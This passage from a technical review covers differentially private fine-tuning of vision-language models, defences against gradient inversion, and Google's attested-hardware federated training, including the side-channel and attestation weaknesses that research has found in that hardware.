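With $\varepsilon = 10$, private training kept about 70% of the improvement on PEDES but only 45% on the radiology images. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the model learned very little about radiology. DP-CLIP did much worse, reaching 18.5% on PEDES and 19.4% on ROCO with $\varepsilon = 10$.

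PEDES was the largest of the four datasets, with about 191,000 training pairs, which probably helped. A larger CLIP model also did better at the same $\varepsilon$, reaching 81.2% on PEDES, so noise does not always hurt a bigger model more, even if LoRA adds more parameters to it.

The smaller groups give each image fewer negatives. Without noise, larger groups generally worked better, but with noise the best size was between about 4 and 16. Li and colleagues warn that choosing the size by repeated training on the private data would use more of the privacy budget. They recommend fixing the size in advance or testing on public data.

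This method would suit a federation because each client could form groups from its own data and send only a clipped sum. Li and colleagues did not test it in this setting, and clients with little or very uniform data might have poor negative examples.

### Private LoRA and LLaVA-type models

A LLaVA-type model's loss is computed separately for each training example, so ordinary DP-SGD applies directly. In *Dual-Priv Pruning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) used it to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA with LoRA, again with the data in one place and one image-text pair as the unit of privacy.

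The paper's own method makes two changes. It merges the less important image tokens before training, leaving about 40% of the original number. After adding noise to the gradient, it updates only the 80% of parameter blocks with the largest noisy gradients. This selection is post-processing of the noisy gradient, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. The method also adds noise to the merged image tokens, but that noise is not part of the guarantee. The table compares accuracy with $\varepsilon = 1$ and without differential privacy.

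| Test | DP-SGD, $\varepsilon = 1$ | Dual-Priv, $\varepsilon = 1$ | Standard training without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ScienceQA) | 81.5% | 84.2% | 81.1% |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 34.5% | 34.7% | 34.9% |
| Everyday photographs (GQA) | 38.6% | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| High-resolution images (MME-RealWorld) | 35.4% | 44.0% | 44.5% |

DP-SGD appears to lower scores very little on three of the tests, but the results are weak evidence for this. The model scored 78.8% on ScienceQA with $\varepsilon = 3$, worse than with the stronger privacy of $\varepsilon = 1$, so random variation may be larger than the effect of the noise. The comparison also doesn't include the model's scores before training, and if it had little left to learn, the noise could not do much harm.

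The small batch size, only 12 examples per step, is another reason for doubt. If LoRA adapted just two matrices in each of the 32 layers, its rank of 128 would give 67 million trainable parameters. With $\sigma = 1$, the norm of the noise would be almost 700 times the largest possible norm of the average gradient.

Federated training adds a problem specific to LoRA. If clients add noise to both matrices, the model multiplies the two noisy results:

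$$(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + BN_A + N_BA + N_BN_A$$

If $B = 2$ and $A = 1$, adding noise of 0.5 to each raises their product from 2 to 3.75. The term that multiplies the two noise values together grows with the square of the noise, so it dominates when the noise is large.

In *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by training the two matrices in alternate steps, so that no step adds noise to both. Their method, LA-LoRA, also smooths each noisy gradient by averaging neighbouring entries. They tested it on an image-only model, Swin-B, with eight clients and very unevenly spread data. The unit of privacy protection was one training example, and each client added its own noise. The table shows accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs.

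| Method | $\varepsilon = 3$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Train both matrices together | 30.6% | 30.2% |
| Keep $A$ fixed and train $B$ | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Alternate between rounds | 44.2% | 43.9% |
| Alternate between steps (LA-LoRA) | 62.0% | 60.7% |

The differences were much smaller on RoBERTa, a text-only model. Its accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive, with $\varepsilon = 1$, was 90.7% when clients trained both matrices together and 92.7% with LA-LoRA.

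The main comparison includes no model trained without differential privacy, so the total accuracy lost to the noise is unclear. Uneven data seems to affect accuracy more than the choice between these two values of $\varepsilon$. With more evenly spread data and $\varepsilon = 3$, LA-LoRA reached 80.8% on Tiny-ImageNet.

These values of $\varepsilon$ apply to outsiders who see only the combined model. The server sees each client's update separately, and Liu, Miao and colleagues calculate that its $\varepsilon$ is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{N/q}$, where $N$ is the number of clients and $q$ is the fraction taking part in each round. An $\varepsilon$ of 1 for outsiders therefore becomes 4 for the server in the image tests, which have eight clients with half taking part, and 10 in the text tests, which have 20 clients with a fifth taking part.

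### Defences without a guarantee

Many defences, such as clipping alone, change the gradient without limiting what it can reveal. Adding noise without clipping also sets no limit, because a single unusual record can have a gradient much larger than the noise.

Two defences from 2026 are more selective about what they change. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a defence for text-only models against attacks such as DAGER. The client freezes the attention layers, so it sends no gradients for them. It then adds noise to the gradients of the embedding table and the other large layers, so that words in the text no longer stand out. On most of the models tested, DAGER's ROUGE-1 score fell from nearly 100 to between 2 and 9. The paper's text gives a maximum of 0.5, which does not match its table.

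GRAB, which searches for text that matches the gradient, still worked. Its score fell only from 53 to 46 on Wikipedia text and rose from 39 to 53 on dialogues. Each test used only three to five sentences, so the rise may be due to chance.

Protecting some parts of a model can also make other parts easier to attack. On GPT-2 XL, blocking the attention layers and the embedding table raised the score of an attack on the remaining layers from 17 to 29. Adding noise to those remaining layers reduced the score to 4, but on the smaller GPT-2 it stayed at 27. A stricter setting replaced those layers' gradients entirely with noise, which lowered the score to between 2 and 3 on both models but prevented the layers from learning anything from the data.

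*AEGIS* acknowledges that its method has no $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee. The tests covered one client taking one training step. The method also does not cover the layer that embeds image patches, so it would need changes before a client could use it to train a whole vision-language model.

The paper also argues that DP-SGD noise fails to stop DAGER even at a standard deviation of 0.1, but it reports no $\varepsilon$ for that comparison. Even if the clients had clipped their gradients to length 1, that noise would give an $\varepsilon$ of about 98 for a single update. The result is therefore little evidence about whether differential privacy with a small $\varepsilon$ would stop DAGER.

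Ren and Zhang's defence, NODE, adds noise only at right angles to each true gradient, so that the update still moves the model in a useful direction. For example, a client with the gradient (3, 4) could add (−8, 6) and send (−5, 10). Ren and Zhang tested NODE on image classifiers, including one for chest X-rays, against five known inversion attacks.

But NODE keeps the angle between the true and altered gradients fixed, at a cosine similarity of 0.45 in the example. An attacker who knows the model and has a candidate image can calculate the image's gradient and check whether it has exactly that similarity to the client's message. If the client trained on one image, a wrong candidate would almost never match. Noise exactly at right angles to the true gradient therefore cannot provide useful differential privacy, even if it stops an attacker from reconstructing the image.

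Ren and Zhang prove a safety condition, but it only concerns the distance between the original image and images whose gradients match the altered gradient. It doesn't cover an attacker who knows how the client altered the gradient and adjusts the search accordingly.

Testing a defence against fixed attacks can prove that it leaks, but not that it is safe. For example, noise that reduced DAGER's score to zero had little effect on the later TIGER attack. Tests are still useful alongside a formal guarantee, because an attack's success gives a lower bound on the true $\varepsilon$, while the proof gives an upper bound.

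In Li and colleagues' results for private training, the lower bound on $\varepsilon$ from an attack was far below the upper bound from the proof. Without privacy, an attack on one of their models found 65.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Ignoring $\delta$ and sampling error, this means that $\varepsilon$ was at least $\ln 65.2$, or about 4.2, with no upper limit. With private training at $\varepsilon = 10$, the attack found at most 2.6% of members on any dataset, which only shows that $\varepsilon$ was at least 0.96. A stronger attack could raise that lower bound, but the proof rules out anything above 10.

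## Uploading encrypted data to attested hardware instead of keeping it local

When a server adds the noise for differential privacy, clients normally have to trust the operator to add it. On 2 October 2026, Google's Daly and colleagues announced a training system that lets outsiders check that it does. Federated learning originally meant that phones trained the model and kept their training data local. In this system, phones encrypt the data and upload it, and Google trains the model on servers whose hardware is meant to stop Google from reading the data.

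### How a server proves which program it runs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) shields a running program and its data from whoever operates the machine. Google uses two versions, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which protect whole virtual machines. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so an administrator can start or stop the program but cannot read its data.

A phone also needs to know which program will decrypt its data. It finds out through remote attestation:

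1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, of the first software it loads. Each layer of software then does the same for the next, up to the program itself.
2. The processor signs a report on what it loaded, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The signed evidence also covers a public encryption key, whose private half exists only inside the TEE.
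3. The phone checks the signatures, compares the fingerprints with those it accepts, and encrypts its data with the public key.

Deleting the line of code that adds noise would change the fingerprint. A fingerprint doesn't show what a program does, so Google publishes the source code, which anyone can compile to check that the fingerprints match.

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) described an earlier version of the design, in which phones still calculated their own gradients and uploaded them encrypted. The 2026 system moves that calculation to the server as well.

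### One upload from phone to model

Suppose a phone has text that could help train a language model for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, the upload proceeds as follows:

1. The phone receives a public key and an access policy. The policy contains the full training program, written in Python, and the fingerprints of the software allowed to run it.
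2. The phone checks that the policy and the key service's software both appear in a public log. Google therefore cannot give one phone a special policy that nobody else can see.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, binds it to the policy and uploads it. Its work is now finished.
4. Later, a TEE on the server asks the key service for the decryption keys. The key service, which also runs in TEEs, releases them only if the software asking for them matches the policy.
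5. The TEE runs the training program, sharing the work with other TEEs after checking their attestation. It releases only the model, with noise added for differential privacy.

The phone has to verify only the key service, which then verifies every other machine. This saves bandwidth, and the machines that process the data don't have to be running when the phone uploads it, according to *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025).

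The last step protects privacy only if the program it runs does. The system can run any Python program that the policy names, and the program's author is responsible for anonymising the results. In a published example, the program stops if its privacy loss would exceed a set limit, but an auditor has to read the program to confirm this. The log allows a bad policy to be seen but does not prevent it.

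Crashes are another risk, because rerunning a round with fresh noise reveals more about the data. If an operator could release the same result 100 times with fresh noise each time, averaging the copies would reduce the noise to a tenth. The key service therefore records how far each program has got. For example, a program that releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206 can restart from the end of any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier.

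The keys also expire, after which nobody should be able to decrypt the uploads. This limit is less certain than the others because TEEs have no trusted clock and the operator supplies the time. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify it.

### Results on Gboard

Daly and colleagues compared the new system with Google's earlier one, which trained on phones. Both models in the table process only text.

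| Model | Measure | Training on phones | Training in TEEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Devices whose data was used | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| English | Privacy loss (zCDP) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| English | Equivalent $\varepsilon$ at $\delta = 10^{-10}$ | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| English | Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The values of $\varepsilon$ come from the conversion formula given earlier, which understates the protection. For Gaussian noise with these zCDP values, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% could detect at most 2.5% of participants in the old model and 0.7% in the new one.

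In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people using the new English model typed at about the same speed and changed Gboard's suggestions about as often as people using the existing model.

The better privacy comes mainly from scheduling. On phones, each training round can use only the devices available at the time. While the old system trained the Japanese model, 35.5 million devices were available, but 20.5 million never received work and 6.5 million received work but never finished it. Others took part repeatedly, and each time added to their privacy loss.

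The new system collects the data first, so the program can spread each device's contributions as far apart as possible. For the English model, it had 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 per round, enough for about 1,800 rounds before reusing any. Over 5,000 rounds, no device contributed more than three times, compared with up to eight in the old system. To reach a zCDP of 0.232, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old one would have needed 9.54.

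The operator can currently see which encrypted uploads each round uses, though not what they contain, so random sampling doesn't improve the calculated privacy guarantee. Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads or requesting more of them than the program needs, which could strengthen the guarantee.

### What it would take to train a vision-language model

So far, Daly and colleagues have trained models of up to 10 million parameters. They have not reported training a vision-language model, and a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA would be 700 times the size of their largest model. They list using graphics processors (GPUs) in the worker TEEs and speeding up communication between the machines as future work.

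A related Google system runs a larger model in a TEE but does not train it. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic, and the system releases only noisy totals. This version of Gemma can process images, but the system gives it only text. In 2025, Cheu and colleagues were adding support for Nvidia's H100 GPUs, which have their own protected mode, to run models with more than 20 billion parameters.

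For vision-language models, uploading data would mean that the phone does not need the roughly 14.5 GB of memory that training even a 2-billion-parameter model took in the tests described earlier. The phone might also send less data, since an uncompressed colour image of 336 by 336 pixels is 339 KB, and 50 of them are about as large as one 17 MB LoRA update.

Differential privacy would not necessarily be harder either, because the LoRA example for LLaVA trains only 8.4 million parameters, fewer than Google's largest model in this system has. The main obstacle is running LLaVA's billions of frozen parameters inside protected hardware.

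Hospitals could use the same approach. Eichner and colleagues suggest that institutions that do not trust one another could process their data centrally in TEEs, which would be much simpler than a training system spread across all of them. But each hospital would have to let its scans leave the building, although encrypted, and some hospitals may have joined a federation to avoid that.

### What the operator can learn without decrypting anything

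A program's running time, memory use and messages can depend on the data it processes. An attacker who measures them to learn about that data is using a side channel. Differential privacy adds noise to the released result, which does not help if the attacker can observe the program before the noise is added.

*SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) measured such leaks on AMD's SEV-SNP hardware. The operator's software can make parts of the protected memory temporarily unavailable and record which 4 KB page the program asks for next. By monitoring the processor's cache, it can narrow the location to 64 bytes. AMD's encryption also always produces the same ciphertext for the same value at the same address, so the operator can see whether a value has changed.

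Researchers tested an attack on code that Google had deployed to find new words typed on Gboard, using web addresses as the example data. The operator submits many fake uploads containing "normal.com", then lets in one real upload from the victim. If that upload also contains "normal.com", the program adds one to an existing count. If it contains "embarrassing.com", the program creates a new entry, which takes longer and uses different memory. The deployed code leaked enough information to tell the two cases apart, and the attack was right every time on a simplified version.

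A harder test used 1,000 popular web addresses. The attack always detected whether the victim's address was one of 301 that might reveal a language or location, such as "google.co.jp". It was less reliable at identifying the exact address, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the best guess without side channels and 1 is perfect.

*Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues at Google, March 2026) describes two leaks that are easier to observe. The first is the length of the encrypted messages between TEEs, which anyone watching the network could see. In the paper's example, a message was 190 bytes long if the victim's data belonged to a group already in the table and 217 bytes if it started a new one. The second is memory use, which jumps when a table outgrows its space. An operator can fill the table with fake uploads until one more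 new entry would trigger the jump.

Their countermeasures apply differential privacy to the side channels. Random padding hides the true length of each message, and Google has added it to its published code. For memory, they propose growing the table at a random point before it is full, but had not implemented this. They list message timing and memory access patterns as open problems.

These two studies examined programs that count things rather than train models. Most of a neural network's arithmetic follows the same steps whatever the data, so training may leak less than a growing table does. But preparing the data can still leak information. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, in *TDXRay*, attacked Intel's TDX while a language model split a user's prompt into tokens. They reconstructed most of the text from the memory accesses of a single run, with an average similarity to the original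 of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3.

The captions and questions used to train a vision-language model would be exposed in the same way if the server tokenised them. To avoid this, phones could tokenise the text before uploading it, or the server could use the tokeniser that Hornetz and colleagues designed to access memory identically for any text. Images might leak during decompression, because the steps depend on the image's content, but none of these studies tested that.

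AMD plans to address the ciphertext leak on newer processors. But Zhang and colleagues report that AMD, Intel and Arm all exclude page and cache leaks from the protection they promise, and leave them to software developers. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding new side channels, so their system for statistics adds secure aggregation inside the TEE.

An attack on attestation could do more damage. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. It extracts the secret seed used to derive the key that signs attestation reports. An attacker with that seed could presumably sign a report for software that the processor is not running. A phone that accepted the report might encrypt its data for a program that copies it.

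### Letting phones audit the server

With DP-FTRL, the form of differential privacy that Google uses for Gboard, the server has to store the noise from earlier rounds. A trusted execution environment (TEE) loses its memory when it crashes. If it saves an encrypted copy of that memory to an ordinary disk, the operator can start two TEEs from the copy, and neither can detect the other.

Suppose both would add noise of 30 in the next round. The operator gives the first a victim's value of 5 along with fake clients that send zero, so it returns 35. The operator gives the second only fake clients, so it returns 30. The difference, 5, is the victim's exact value.

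In Google's system, several TEEs keep this record in memory together with the decryption keys. An operator who restarts them all to erase the record also destroys the keys, so the old uploads become unreadable. This protects privacy, but a large enough failure would lose the data.

Takagi and Hasegawa (2026), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, propose using the phones as auditors instead. Their server needs only one small TEE, which can save its state to disk and recover from a crash. In each round, it produces a signed proof that its state correctly follows from the previous one. Randomly chosen phones check the proof, and the TEE completes the sum only if they approve.

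To get away with fraud, a dishonest operator would need enough of its own fake clients among the auditors. As a simplified example, if a tenth of all clients were fake and one honest auditor out of eight were enough to stop the fraud, the operator's chance of success would be $0.1^8$, or 1 in 100 million. Takagi and Hasegawa give the same figure as an example of the failure rate their system can reach, and report that auditing adds only a small, constant overhead for each phone.

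Like the main secure aggregation protocols, the proposal needs a trusted register to confirm that not too many clients are fake. Its privacy proof also does not cover side channels. But phones still calculate their own updates, so an attacker who broke into the TEE would get updates, not raw training data.

### Whom users have to trust

The table compares Google's new system with training on phones, where secure aggregation hides the updates and the phones jointly add the noise.

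| | Training on phones | Training in TEEs |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves the phone | A masked update | Encrypted training data |
| What confidentiality depends on | Enough honest, real clients | The processor's security, and a manufacturer that does not help the operator |
| Effect of fake clients | Less noise protects the real ones | The noise stays the same, but fake uploads can amplify side channels |
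| What an attacker gets by breaking the protection | An update, which they still have to invert | The training data itself |

The bottom row contains the main argument against the new design. The obstacles to gradient inversion do not help if an attacker obtains the decryption keys. The operator also stores users' data centrally again, although it should not be able to read that data. If the operator kept copies of the uploads, deleting the keys would protect those copies only while the encryption remained secure.

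However, outsiders can check much more than they could in Google's old system, where nobody outside the company could verify what the server did. Now anyone can read the programs allowed to process the data, even if their phone doesn't take part. Eichner and colleagues argue that an attack requires both a hardware failure and an operator willing to exploit it. That is reassuring if the main worry is an outside intruder or a single dishonest employee, but less so if it is the operator itself.

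Users still have to trust the software on their phone to check the log and encrypt the data correctly. Google publishes this code, but Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that the apps containing it may be proprietary, and that outsiders may be unable to confirm that the code in an app matches the published version.

### Whether this is still federated learning

Google justifies still calling this federated learning by its 2024 definition, which requires clients to control their data but not to store it. By that definition, the new system is arguably more federated than the old one, because before uploading anything, a phone can identify every program that may ever read its data, and its owner can still opt out.

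The argument against calling this federated learning is that people associate the name with data staying on the device. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* uses the words "Raw data stays on the device" to describe traditional federated analytics, a related method for collecting statistics. In the new system, the phones do no training and the server has everyone's data in one place. "Centralised training in attested hardware" would be a more accurate name.

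The stronger case is against calling this federated learning, because the name hides the change that matters most to users, which is that their data leaves their device. Someone who agreed to federated learning to keep their photos on their phone has not agreed to upload them, even with strong encryption. A privacy notice should state where the data goes and what protects it there.
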